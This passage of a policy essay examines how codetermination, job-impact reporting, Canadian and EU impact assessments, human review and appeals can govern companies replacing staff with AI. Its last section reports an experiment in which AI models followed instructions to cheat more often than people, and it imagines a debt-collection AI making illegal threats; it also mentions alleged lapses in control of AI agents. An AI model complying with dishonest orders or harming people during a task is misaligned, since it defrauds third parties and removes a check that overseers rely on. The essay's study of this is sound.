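The European Union's AI Act adds a right for workers to be told before their employer starts using a high-risk AI system at work. Covington says this right can be enforced through court action and fines. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, including this one, until at least December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

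#### Councils compared with worker directors

| | Worker directors | Works council |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions they can reach | Strategy, large investments, choice of executives | Systems that can monitor staff, guidelines for hiring and dismissal |
| Power to stop a decision | Only if enough shareholder directors agree | Yes, until there is an agreement or an arbitration ruling |
| Power over mass redundancies | A minority vote, or half the votes without the casting vote | Consultation and compensation |
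| Employees needed | More than 500, or more than 2,000 for half the seats | 5 |

A works council covers a narrower set of questions than the board, but on those questions it has more power than worker directors who hold a third of the board's seats. An employer who ignores the council can lose in court, whereas shareholder directors can outvote the worker directors. The board deals with larger questions, though, including whether to replace the workforce at all.

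Board seats and works councils may also work better together. A worker director who hears about an AI project early can help the council prepare to negotiate, within the limits of the board's confidentiality rules. Jäger and colleagues estimated that worker directors raised pay by 2.8% to 4.0% in industries where works councils are common, and not at all elsewhere. The difference is too uncertain to be more than a hint. If it is real, a works council also becomes weaker when its company falls below 500 employees, because it loses its source inside the boardroom.

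Employers sometimes complain that works councils hold back new technology. Jäger and colleagues cite research from 2007 that found no link between councils and lower investment. That research predates modern AI, and a council that accepts a new machine may still insist on restricting software that records every keystroke. Consent rights are also partly meant to allow delay, because a council that could never delay anything would have nothing to bargain with.

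### Do small effects mean weak powers?

Supporters of codetermination can reply that worker directors achieve little because they have so little power. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer take this explanation seriously in *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2021). In surveys and interviews, worker representatives mostly say they have little influence over company decisions, except on immediate working conditions. If the other directors can always outvote them, worker directors may improve the board's discussions without changing its decisions.

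Evidence from the coal and steel industries supports this view. Since 1951, workers in their larger companies have had as many board seats as shareholders. *Labor in the Boardroom* cites a 1981 study by Jan Svejnar, which found that this raised average wages by about 6%. That is more than is likely according to the later study of one-third representation, but Svejnar had only industry averages, so something else that happened in coal and steel could have caused the increase.

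Productivity rose in Finland after a fairly weak reform, which is harder to fit with the idea that only power matters. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer point out that European managers consult their staff a great deal even in companies without worker directors, so adding a few directors may change little. Studies have not found larger effects in industries where fewer workers have union agreements, which is evidence against another explanation they considered, that strong unions and labour laws leave worker directors with nothing to add.

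How these results apply to a company run mostly by AI depends on why managers listen to workers now. If they listen because they need workers to cooperate, informal consultation will decline as the workforce shrinks, and a legal right to a seat will become more valuable than past studies suggest. But worker directors have also had bargaining power because the workers they represent could strike or work less hard. Unanimous votes may partly reflect management's wish to avoid that. The other directors might be less willing to compromise with a director who represents 400 people, most of whom the company could replace.

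Wages are also an incomplete measure of what worker directors do. They might persuade a board to retrain people before bringing in AI, or to keep human review of dismissals, without raising anyone's pay. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer found some evidence of slightly greater job security, though this may come with less hiring. If AI mainly replaces entry-level workers, that trade-off would be bad for young people, who would have fewer chances of being hired without having had a vote.

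### Who speaks for the people who left?

Only current employees can vote for worker directors or works councils. Once the example company has replaced 2,600 people, the remaining 400 choose all the worker representatives. Many of those 400 may be well-paid engineers who maintain the AI systems and would gain from more automation. Others may oppose automation because they fear being replaced next. Neither group has a strong reason to use its influence to help former colleagues, and it would be unfair to expect them to risk their own jobs to do so.

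Union seats could help, because a union also represents people at other companies and sometimes people out of work. The 1976 Act reserves two of the six worker seats for union representatives, but the One-Third Participation Act reserves none. Unions therefore lose their guaranteed seats when a company shrinks to 2,000 employees, just as more people begin to need someone outside the company to represent them.

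When workers have four seats, the law requires only two to go to current employees, so staff could elect a union official, or perhaps a laid-off colleague, to one of the others. Laid-off workers would still depend on the generosity of those who kept their jobs. A stronger rule would let people vote for some years after their employer replaced them, much as coal and steel workers keep their board seats for six years after their company shrinks. Former employees would then have a say in how the company used the systems that took over their work, though people it never hired would still have none.

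## Compulsory reporting on jobs and social impact

Compulsory reporting might help the people whom codetermination leaves out, because a company must give information to the government or the public regardless of who works there.

Reporting can change a company's behaviour if the company has to report, someone independent checks the report, and someone with power over the company acts on it. Errors in the company's figures can go unnoticed if nobody checks them, and the company can publish an embarrassing figure and change nothing if nobody with power over it acts. Laws in the United States and the European Union fall short on different conditions.

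### The American bill on AI and jobs

The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would require listed companies and federal agencies to report quarterly to the Department of Labor on how AI has affected their American workforce. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced it on 5 November 2025. Warner said that "good policy starts with good data" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost*, 2025). The bill would inform lawmakers but not restrict layoffs.

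Each report would have to give the number of:

- people laid off because AI replaced or automated their work;
- people hired because of AI;
- posts occupied in the previous quarter that the employer has decided not to fill because of AI;
- people the employer is retraining because of AI.

An employer would count a case only if it was "substantially due" to AI. The bill doesn't define that phrase, so each employer would have to decide what it means.

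Counting unfilled posts is a good idea, because a company can shrink without laying anyone off. Suppose the example company's staff were all in the United States, and it laid off 1,000 people and didn't replace another 1,600 who left. A count of layoffs would show 1,000 lost jobs, while reports under the bill could show all 2,600. The reports would still miss jobs that were never created. A growing company that used AI instead of hiring 500 graduates would have nothing to report. If a company cancelled its contract with a call centre because AI now answered the phones, the call centre might attribute its own layoffs to losing a customer rather than to AI.

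The figures would also arrive late. After each quarter ends, employers would have 30 days to report and the department would have 60 days to publish its own report. The public should therefore learn about an early January layoff by 30 May. But the bill tells the department to summarise the reports it receives during a quarter, and employers would normally submit their January to March figures in April. Read literally, the bill would let the department wait until late August to publish those figures.

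More seriously, the bill has no penalty for failing to report and requires no audit. Other federal law punishes deliberate lies to the government, but it would be hard to prove that an employer lied about whether AI was a substantial reason for a layoff. The bill also gives workers no right to challenge their employer's answer.

It is also unclear whether the public would see each company's figures. The department would have to publish the data behind its reports, and the bill provides confidentiality only for unlisted companies, which regulations could later add to the reporting requirement. This suggests that listed companies' figures could become public. If the department published only industry totals, a union or journalist wouldn't know which employer to question.

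The duty would apply to listed companies however many people they employ, so the example company would still have to report when it had only 400 staff. But the bill counts changes in jobs, so once the 2,600 jobs had gone, the company could truthfully report zero every quarter while its AI systems made more decisions than ever.

In September 2026, the legislation-tracking website PolicySoup still listed the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* as in committee. The U.S. House version (2026), which Representative Steven Horsford drafted in April, has the same terms.

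Warner has also introduced the Workforce Transparency Act with the Republican senator Ted Budd. The bill would set up a voluntary scheme for companies to send the Department of Labor data on which tasks people use AI for, where they use it and how this changes. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support the bill, according to *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI’s Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

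Unlike employers' reports, data on how people use AI don't require anyone to decide why a worker lost their job. An AI provider can count how often its customers use a system to process insurance claims, for example. But companies would anonymise and combine the data before sending them, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's summary of the *Workforce Transparency Act* (2026). The public therefore couldn't use the data to hold a particular employer to account, and a company that disliked what its data showed could stop taking part.

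### New York asked employers about automation

New York employers with at least 50 full-time employees must notify the state before larger layoffs, generally those of 25 or more people, according to SHRM's *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act*. In March 2025 the state added a checkbox to the notice form. Employers tick it if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs and must then name the technology, according to the National Law Review.

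More than 160 companies filed notices over the following year, and none attributed its layoffs to automation. They included Amazon and Goldman Sachs, which both use AI in their businesses, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Related Layoffs Test New York’s Ability to Track Job Losses* (2026).

A rough calculation shows how surprising this is. Suppose automation contributed to layoffs at a fraction $p$ of companies, that the companies' situations were independent of one another, and that they all answered honestly. The chance that none of 160 companies would tick the box is

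$$(1-p)^{160}.$$

The chance is 20% if $p$ is 1%, 4% if $p$ is 2%, and about 1 in 3,700 if $p$ is 5%. So if employers answered honestly, automation probably played a part at no more than two or three companies in a hundred. A share that low is hard to believe, because the question covers ordinary software and warehouse machines as well as AI.

The result doesn't prove that employers lied. Some may have hired too many people in earlier years, or cut staff to help pay for AI that wasn't yet doing those workers' jobs. The same employers might exaggerate AI's role to investors, who like to hear that a company can do more with fewer people. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, claimed in April 2026 that more than 100,000 Americans had lost their jobs in AI-driven layoffs. If his figure relies on companies' public explanations, such exaggeration could make it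 too high.

Employers had little to gain by ticking the box, and doing so could bring bad publicity. SHRM reported that the governor's original proposal would also have required employers who laid people off because of AI to give them access to training. This would have helped the workers but given employers another reason not to mention AI. Shawn Matthew Clark, an employment lawyer, told SHRM that the proposal didn't explain how the state would use the answers.

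The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), a bill Senator Cooney introduced in January, would require disclosure by statute, so a later governor acting alone couldn't remove the question. But the answers would probably be no more accurate unless the state checked them, perhaps by comparing them with what companies tell their investors.

### How the EU reduced its reporting requirements

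The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, adopted in 2022, requires companies to describe how they affect people and the environment, and how social and environmental matters affect their business. They must follow detailed standards and report whatever is important. A company that replaced most of its staff should therefore discuss the change, but the rules don't require it to state how many jobs it lost to AI.

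An outside auditor must check the report, but only to a standard called limited assurance. Roughly, this means the auditor found no sign of serious error after doing fewer tests than in an audit of a company's accounts. The EU had planned to consider a stricter standard later, but it dropped that plan to save companies money when it passed *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), a law to simplify reporting.

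The new law also lets companies leave out trade secrets, including technological information, if they disclose that they have used the exemption. They can leave out other commercially sensitive facts only if the report still gives a fair and balanced picture, a condition that doesn't apply to trade secrets. The example company could probably keep the workings of its hiring system secret, but it would have trouble claiming that the loss of 2,600 jobs was a trade secret.

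The most important change is to which companies must report. The original law covered companies that met at least two of three size criteria, as the law firm Eubelius' *Omnibus I package* explains, while the new law covers only those that exceed both of two limits. About 90% of the companies previously covered no longer have to report, according to the Audit Committee Institute (2026).

The EU also narrowed its due diligence directive, which requires companies to look for and address harm to human rights and the environment in their business and supply chains. Companies that break those rules could face fines of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*. The table applies the old and new limits in both laws to the example company, assuming it has more than €25 million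 in assets.

| EU rule | With 3,000 employees | With 400 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Original reporting test: two of 250 employees, €50 million turnover and €25 million in assets | Must report | Must report |
| New reporting test: more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million turnover | Must report | Need not report |
| Original due diligence test: more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million turnover | Covered | Not covered |
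| New due diligence test: more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion turnover | Not covered | Not covered |

Under the original reporting test, the company would have to report even with no employees left, because its turnover and assets would be enough. Under the new test, it can stop reporting once it has 1,000 employees or fewer, even though its turnover is twice the limit.

The EU justifies the new limits by saying that the largest companies affect people most and can best afford to report. This usually makes sense, but when AI does most of the work, the number of employees is a poor measure of a company's effect on people or its ability to pay. The example company serves as many customers as before and, with lower wage costs, can probably afford a report more easily.

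Even the year of the job cuts might go unreported, because the limit applies to the average number of employees over a financial year. If the company has 3,000 employees for the first $m$ months and 400 for the rest, its average is

$$\frac{3{,}000m + 400(12-m)}{12}.$$

This is above 1,000 only if $m$ is greater than about 2.8. If the company's financial year began in January and all the cuts took effect before late March, its average would be below 1,000. Under German accounting law, a company's duties usually change only after it has been below a size limit for two years in a row, which would close this gap if Germany applied the rule here.

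A company that shrinks to 1,000 employees or fewer can also refuse some of its customers' questions. A larger company preparing its own report may ask its suppliers how they treat their workers, but a supplier of this size can decline to give information beyond what a simpler voluntary standard covers, even if its contract says otherwise. The EU wanted to protect small firms from paperwork, but this protection depends only on the number of employees, so it would cover a company with 400 staff and €900 million in turnover.

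The EU's test for companies based elsewhere would avoid these problems. Those companies must report if they have more than €450 million in turnover in the EU and a subsidiary or branch there with turnover above €200 million, however many people they employ. An American company with 400 employees and €900 million in European sales could therefore have to publish a report when the German company didn't.

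For now, the example company's reporting duties also depend on Germany, because an EU directive generally takes effect through national law. According to PwC's *Aktuelle Entwicklungen zur Umsetzung der CSRD in deutsches Recht*, Germany's governing parties proposed in March 2026 to copy the new EU limits into German law, which would also free companies below those limits from an older duty to report on social matters. That duty applies only above 500 employees, so the example company would be exempt after its cuts anyway. By December, Germany still hadn't put the directive into law, according to the Bundestag's *Umsetzung der Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive* (2026).

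Germany's trade union confederation, the DGB (2026), objected that the EU was cutting the content of the reports as well as the number of companies that publish them. It had hoped that common standards and compulsory outside checks would make the reports better and easier to compare. The European Commission has until April 2031 to report on whether the requirement should again cover more companies.

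### Evidence from pay-gap reporting

The best evidence that reporting changes companies' behaviour comes from laws about the gap between men's and women's pay. These laws apply only to companies above a certain size, so researchers can compare companies just above that size with slightly smaller ones, before and after a law takes effect.

Denmark passed a law in 2006 that made companies with at least 35 employees give their staff pay figures for men and women. *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?* (Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues, 2022) found that the law narrowed the pay gap by about 2 percentage points, or 13% of the original gap. Most of the change came from slower growth in men's pay. The companies' productivity fell, but they also spent less on wages, so their profits didn't change measurably.

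Since 2018, British employers with at least 250 staff have had to publish their gender pay gaps in a form anyone can compare. In *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality*, Duchini, Simion and colleagues estimate that the requirement narrowed the gap by 19% at affected companies, again by slowing the growth of men's pay. The gap seems to have narrowed more at employers that faced more public attention, though the evidence for this is weaker.

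From 2011, an Austrian law required larger companies to give their staff pay figures in confidence, but Gulyas, Seitz and Sinha (2023), in *Does Pay Transparency Affect the Gender Wage Gap?*, found no clear change in men's or women's pay. Publicity may explain why the British law did better, but Danish companies didn't have to publish their figures either. Reporting can therefore change pay but doesn't always, and even the successful laws left most of the gap in place.

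Reports on AI and jobs can be expected to achieve less than reports on pay gaps, for several reasons. Any company can calculate a pay gap from its payroll, and an auditor can repeat the calculation. But the number of jobs lost to AI depends on how many people the company would have employed without it, which nobody can observe. Suppose an insurer loses a large customer, closes two offices and introduces an AI claims system in the same year, then cuts 500 jobs. Its managers could honestly disagree about whether AI caused 50 of those losses or 400.

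Cost also matters. Companies in Denmark and Britain narrowed their pay gaps mainly by giving men smaller raises, which saved them money, whereas keeping people whose work AI could do would be an expense. If the example company spent €60,000 a year on each of the 2,600 employees it replaced, it would save €156 million a year before paying for the AI. A critical newspaper article is unlikely to outweigh that, and investors might reward the company for reporting that AI had replaced so many people.

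Pay-gap reports also work partly because employers need to attract staff. In a survey for *Wage Responses to Gender Pay Gap Reporting Requirements* (Blundell, 2021), many women said they would accept 2.5% less pay to avoid an employer with a large pay gap. This preference can put pressure on a company that hires hundreds of people a year, but it matters much less to one that is replacing its workforce with AI. Reporting may therefore lose some of its effect in the companies that AI has changed most.

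It would help to ask companies for facts they can count, such as how many people they employ, how many beginners they hire, how much they spend on AI, and how many decisions their systems make without human review. Researchers could then estimate AI's effect by comparing companies, without relying on employers to explain their own layoffs. The reports would also stay useful after the job cuts ended, because a company with 400 employees would still have to describe what its AI systems were doing.

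### Who checks the reports?

An audit makes it riskier to report false figures, but its value depends on what the auditor can see. If California's allegations are right, an auditor who had read only OpenAI's published reports would have missed most of the times the company lost control of its AI agents. Even full access to a company's records may not reveal problems the company has failed to notice. OpenAI says it did not at first notice the attack on Hugging Face.

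Illinois law requires large AI developers to have outside audits. Most of the largest American developers have also promised to bring in outside auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). President Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

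The difference would matter most if an auditor found something serious. A company that signed the accord could dismiss the auditor or ignore the findings without breaking any law. A legal duty gives the state grounds to step in if a developer refuses an audit, but doesn't by itself guarantee that the developer will fix what the auditor finds. The accord could still do some good because six rivals have publicly made the same promise, and each would find it awkward to be the first to break it.

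The public would learn little from Illinois's duty or the accord about the example company, which buys its AI systems from others. An audit of the developer might show that a hiring system was secure and worked as described, but not how many applicants the example company had rejected with it or how many of the company's own recruiters had lost their jobs.

Auditors could check employers' claims about jobs more directly if they could see the plans that managers wrote before buying AI. Managers who propose spending millions on a new system often estimate how many jobs it would cut. If the example company's managers had approved a system because it would replace 2,600 people, and the company then told the government that AI had eliminated no jobs, the auditor could compare the two documents. The auditor would also need a duty to report the discrepancy to a regulator that could fine the company,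 because managers who know about it have little reason to correct it.

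## Impact assessments required before an AI system is used

Managers who plan to buy an AI system usually ask what it will save. An impact assessment requires them to consider whom it may harm as well, and to answer in writing before they use it. Unlike company-wide reports on jobs, which describe what has already happened, an assessment can delay a system until officials finish the assessment, or stop the system if someone whose approval is required refuses. It also concerns a different group, the people the system makes decisions about, such as benefit claimants and job applicants, who may never have worked for the institution.

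Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019. It requires federal departments to complete an impact assessment before they use a system built or bought after 1 April 2020. The European Union's AI Act will require some users of AI to make a similar assessment from December 2027.

### How Canada scores a system

The Canadian directive applies when a department uses technology to make, or help make, a decision that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It therefore covers a system that only recommends refusing a benefit. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive does not cover AI that plays no part in such decisions. The directive also does not apply to private companies.

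Officials complete a questionnaire when they begin designing a system. They complete it again before using the system, to check that their answers match what they built. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives the maximum score for each group of questions. The last column of this table contains invented scores for a system that recommends whether to grant a disability benefit.

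| Group of questions | Maximum score | Disability benefit system |
|---|---|---|
| Project, including the reasons for automating | 22 | 13 |
| System, including who developed it | 17 | 10 |
| Algorithm, including whether it can explain its results | 15 | 10 |
| Type of decision | 8 | 5 |
| Impact on rights, health, income and so on | 52 | 32 |
| Data, including personal information | 55 | 28 |
| Total | 169 | 98 |

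The system gets 98 of 169 points, or 58%, which puts it at Level III, "high impact". But another 41 questions ask what the department is doing to reduce the risks, such as whom it has consulted and how people can challenge a decision. These are worth up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 80% of them, which takes 62 points, deducts 15% from its risk score:

$$\frac{0.85 \times 98}{169} \approx 49\%.$$

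The system is now at Level II. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* attached these duties to each level:

| | Level I (0–25%) | Level II (26–50%) | Level III (51–75%) | Level IV (76–100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the department uses the system | None | Yes | Yes, with published details | Yes, with published details |
| Experts the department must consult | None | One | One | Two |
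| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A person | A person |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's top official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

For the disability benefit, 62 points for precautions would let the system refuse claims on its own, while 61 would require a person to make every final decision. The deduction for precautions usefully gives departments a reason to consult people and set up appeals. But a wrong refusal is just as serious for the person who needs the money, however many precautions the department took.

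The instructions also tell officials who don't know the answer to a question to select its lowest score. If officials couldn't answer questions that would have added 14 points, the disability benefit system would score 84, just under 50%, and fall to Level II without any deduction. Giving unknown answers the highest score would encourage departments to find the answers.

An outside expert might spot a score that is too low, but the department chooses the expert, who may be a contractor it pays. The department can also avoid the review by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. It must publish the expert's findings or a summary, but under the 2023 text it doesn't have to follow the advice. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends including people from affected groups where possible.

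The government updated the directive in June 2025. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft from the previous November, kept the rule about who makes the final decision and proposed notice at every level. Departments would publish a general explanation of each system. When they refused someone at Level II or above, they would also have to give that person the main reasons and explain how officials had used the system's result.

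The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gave 30 risk points to a system that helps manage Employment Insurance work, using an older version of the questionnaire. That put the system at Level I, so the department didn't have to notify anyone or consult an expert. Officers recalculated a claim if the client asked about it, which supports a fairly low score. But a system that helps set the order of work can affect how long people wait for money, and people who aren't notified have little reason to ask about their file.

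### Who checks the departments?

Departments carry out their own impact assessments. Under the 2023 text, the Treasury Board can penalize a department that breaks the rules, but the directive gives claimants no right to enforce it. A department only has to offer claimants the existing ways to challenge a decision, so a claimant who goes to court has to rely on ordinary law. The government issued the directive and can weaken it without a vote in Parliament.

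The 2024 draft would have made departments easier to supervise by requiring them to record complaints and every occasion when a person overrode the system, and to use those records to correct problems. It would also have required ways to challenge a decision to be "timely, effective, and easy to access". But the draft left out the section on penalties, though other federal compliance rules might still apply.

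How often departments comply is unclear. During the directive's third review, consultation participants asked for a public register of systems, stronger oversight, and better assessments that were easier to find, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM*. They also wanted open data on whether institutions were following the directive, according to the Secretariat's *2nd What We Heard Report*. Its *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* then made increasing and verifying compliance a goal. These documents suggest that outsiders had trouble finding out whether departments complied and that officials thought compliance could improve.

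Anyone can read assessments on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*, including one for a mental health benefit for veterans and one for ArriveCAN's recognition of travellers' proof of vaccination. These entries can't be used to calculate a compliance rate, because an assessment that was never made has no entry. A useful register would list every system and the date the department began using it, so that people could see which assessments were missing or late.

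### What the EU requires

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some users of high-risk AI to assess its effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it may affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. They then send the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, but they don't need its approval.

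The Act treats AI that screens job applicants as high-risk, but the example company is an ordinary private employer, so Article 27 doesn't require it to assess the system that rejects applicants. A public hospital using the same software would have to assess it. The example company might still need a data protection impact assessment under the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by a civil society group, warns that organisations don't publish those assessments and that in practice they don't fully cover fundamental rights.

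Article 86 does more for rejected applicants by letting them demand a clear explanation of the AI system's part in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision rests on the output of a high-risk system and significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even if a human made the final decision. The company doesn't have to reconsider, but the explanation might help an applicant bring a discrimination claim.

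Courts may expect these explanations to be easy to understand. In a 2025 case about a similar right under the GDPR, the EU Court of Justice ruled that a complex description of an algorithm isn't enough by itself, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but a law postponing them came into force a few days earlier, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) moves the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits, including the duties in Article 27.

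The start date of Article 86 is less certain. The article is in a different chapter from the duties that the text expressly postpones, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU also postponed the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. A company could therefore argue that nobody can use the right in Article 86 until December 2027.

Some systems will be exempt from the new duties for longer. A provider that sells the first unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the duties, provided it doesn't significantly change the design. A company could therefore buy an exempt hiring system in 2029 if that model first went on sale in November 2027. Older systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply. ECNL expects providers to rush systems to market to take advantage of the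 exemption.

ECNL reports that some in industry wanted to remove the fundamental rights assessment altogether. Users must still carry it out, but they may refer to their data protection assessment for matters already covered there. The European Commission was still preparing a template for the fundamental rights assessment when it described its planned guidance.

### When a person only approves what the system recommends

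Human review is easier to require than to make effective. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It found that many of those automating recruitment probably relied on software without meaningful human involvement and didn't realise it, according to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The sample is too small to estimate how common this is, but the finding suggests that an employer's claim to have a person in charge isn't reliable.

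Reviewers who take the job seriously can still miss errors. In experiments, pilots and doctors sometimes followed wrong advice from a computer when they would have decided correctly without it, a tendency known as automation bias. Disagreeing with the system also takes more effort than agreeing, because the reviewer has to find and explain a reason.

Lack of time makes this worse. Suppose a benefits agency makes 500,000 decisions a year and each reviewer has 1,600 working hours. With $N$ reviewers, the time available for each decision is

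$$t = \frac{1{,}600 \times 3{,}600 \times N}{500{,}000} \approx 11.5N \text{ seconds}.$$

A hundred reviewers would have about 19 minutes for each claim. Five would have 58 seconds, and one would have less than 12 seconds. In all three cases, the agency could say that a person made every final decision. It could therefore make large staff cuts and still formally meet the Canadian requirement, even though the requirement would have lost most of its value.

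Regulators have tried to define what a proper review involves. The *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026) from the EDPS, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, stresses that oversight works only if institutions design and apply it well. The Dutch regulator wants reviewers to consider relevant factors that the algorithm did not, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. In recruitment, the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* says this review must cover every candidate, not only those with high scores. It gives the example of a recruiter who goes through all the scores and answers, can also read the CVs, and then decides. This could be a good safeguard, but not if the recruiter spends only 12 seconds on each applicant.

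Records of how often reviewers override a system, like those in Canada's 2024 draft, can show whether reviewers are catching errors. Suppose 5% of the agency's recommendations are wrong and reviewers change 1% of all recommendations. Even if every change is correct, they catch only a fifth of the errors. To estimate the error rate, the agency could ask experienced officials to decide a random sample of claims without seeing the system's recommendations. A thousand claims at 19 minutes each would take about 320 hours, or a fifth of one person's working year. The officials would make mistakes too, so the agency would have to examine the cases where they disagreed with the system.

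A token review can also deprive people of other rights. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on British public services, explains that people have a right to human intervention, and to contest the decision, when an important decision is "solely automated". A decision that receives a meaningful human review no longer counts as solely automated. If an employer presents a quick click as a meaningful review, applicants may never learn that they could have asked for a real one.

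### Appeals to somebody new

People who think a decision is wrong could instead ask someone who had no part in it to decide again. California has adopted similar rules. Businesses must tell people when they use automated technology to make significant decisions about them, and must let them appeal and ask for human review, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* (2025).

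Appeals make better use of scarce human time than reviewing every rejection. Suppose the example company rejects 12,000 applicants a year. Reviewing each rejection for five minutes would take 1,000 hours. If 3% of those applicants appealed, reviewing each appeal for half an hour would take only 180 hours. A company with 400 employees can spare that time. The new reviewer should see the original application before the system's recommendation, and should be able to reverse the decision.

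The drawback is that most people who receive a wrong decision may never appeal. They may not know that AI was involved, or may be too ill or busy to object. If the system wrongly rejected 600 of the 12,000 applicants and 3% of those 600 appealed, only 18 would get another hearing. After a successful appeal, the company should therefore check other cases for the same mistake, which could help hundreds of people who didn't appeal, and suspend the system if the mistake is common.

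AI could also make appeals much easier to write. If half of the rejected applicants appealed, spending half an hour on each appeal would take 3,000 hours, nearly two full-time jobs. The law would have to require the company to employ enough reviewers, since otherwise the company could spend as little time on each appeal as it spent on the original application.

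## Employees who can refuse, and AI systems built to follow the law

Staff who hear appeals can reverse a decision because a rule lets them, but other employees can obstruct one without such a rule. A payroll clerk whose manager tells her to underpay migrant workers can refuse, resign, call a journalist or report the company to the authorities. Managers who expect this may not give the order.

AI can remove this check without anyone changing a law or a company policy. If the example company replaces its payroll clerks with an AI system, underpaying people is still illegal and carries the same fines, but nobody in the payroll office is left to object to the order or tell an inspector about it later.

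Employees are not a dependable safeguard. Many carry out orders they think are wrong because they can't risk losing their wages. They may also use their power for purposes other than protecting the public. In 2023, OpenAI's staff helped reverse the decision to fire chief executive Sam Altman, which was made by directors whose duty was to the public.

Still, companies find it hard to keep what their employees know from getting out. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic that month and wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives". Later in September, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. If the report is right, the warnings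 failed inside the company but still alerted the public to a possible problem.

### An experiment with dishonest orders

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) measured how often people and AI models carry out instructions to cheat. The study used a game in which participants watch ten rolls of a die and report the results, earning one cent for each point. Honest reports would have earned 35 cents, while reporting a six every time earned 60.

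In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for someone else to do the reporting. The researchers gave these instructions to 975 other people, who earned more if they complied, and to four AI models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3). They then repeated the comparison with a more realistic task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their income, and a 35% tax on it went to the Red Cross.

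People and models nearly always obeyed instructions to be honest. They differed when the instructions called for cheating as much as possible:

| Who received the instructions | How often they fully complied |
|---|---|
| People, in the two tasks | about 25% to 40% |
| AI models, tax task | about 60% |
| AI models, die task | about 95% |

When the researchers swapped the two sets of instructions, the models still complied with those meant for humans, and many humans still refused those meant for machines. So people had not simply written bolder instructions for the machines.

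Other experiments in the study tested how the form of an order affects the honesty of the person giving it. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. This fell to 75% when they had to tell a machine which number to report for each roll, and to about 15% when they only had to set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Companies often give AI systems goals of this kind. If a manager tells a debt collection system to bring in more money, the system may make illegal threats that the manager never ordered, so nobody receives an order they could refuse.

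The researchers also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on most of the models. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message, worked best. This remedy is awkward for a company because someone has to foresee each kind of cheating and write a ban for it. If managers control the instructions, a dishonest manager can also delete the ban.

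The stakes were a few cents, and the human participants were strangers with no career to protect. A real employee might comply more often for fear of dismissal, or less often if the victim was a customer they knew. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to behavior in real workplaces, but the models cheated more often than the human participants in two quite different tasks.

The difference becomes larger when a fraud needs several people. Suppose it takes five employees, each of whom would go along with it 40% of the time, whatever the others did. The chance that all five comply is

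$$0.4^5 \approx 1\%.$$

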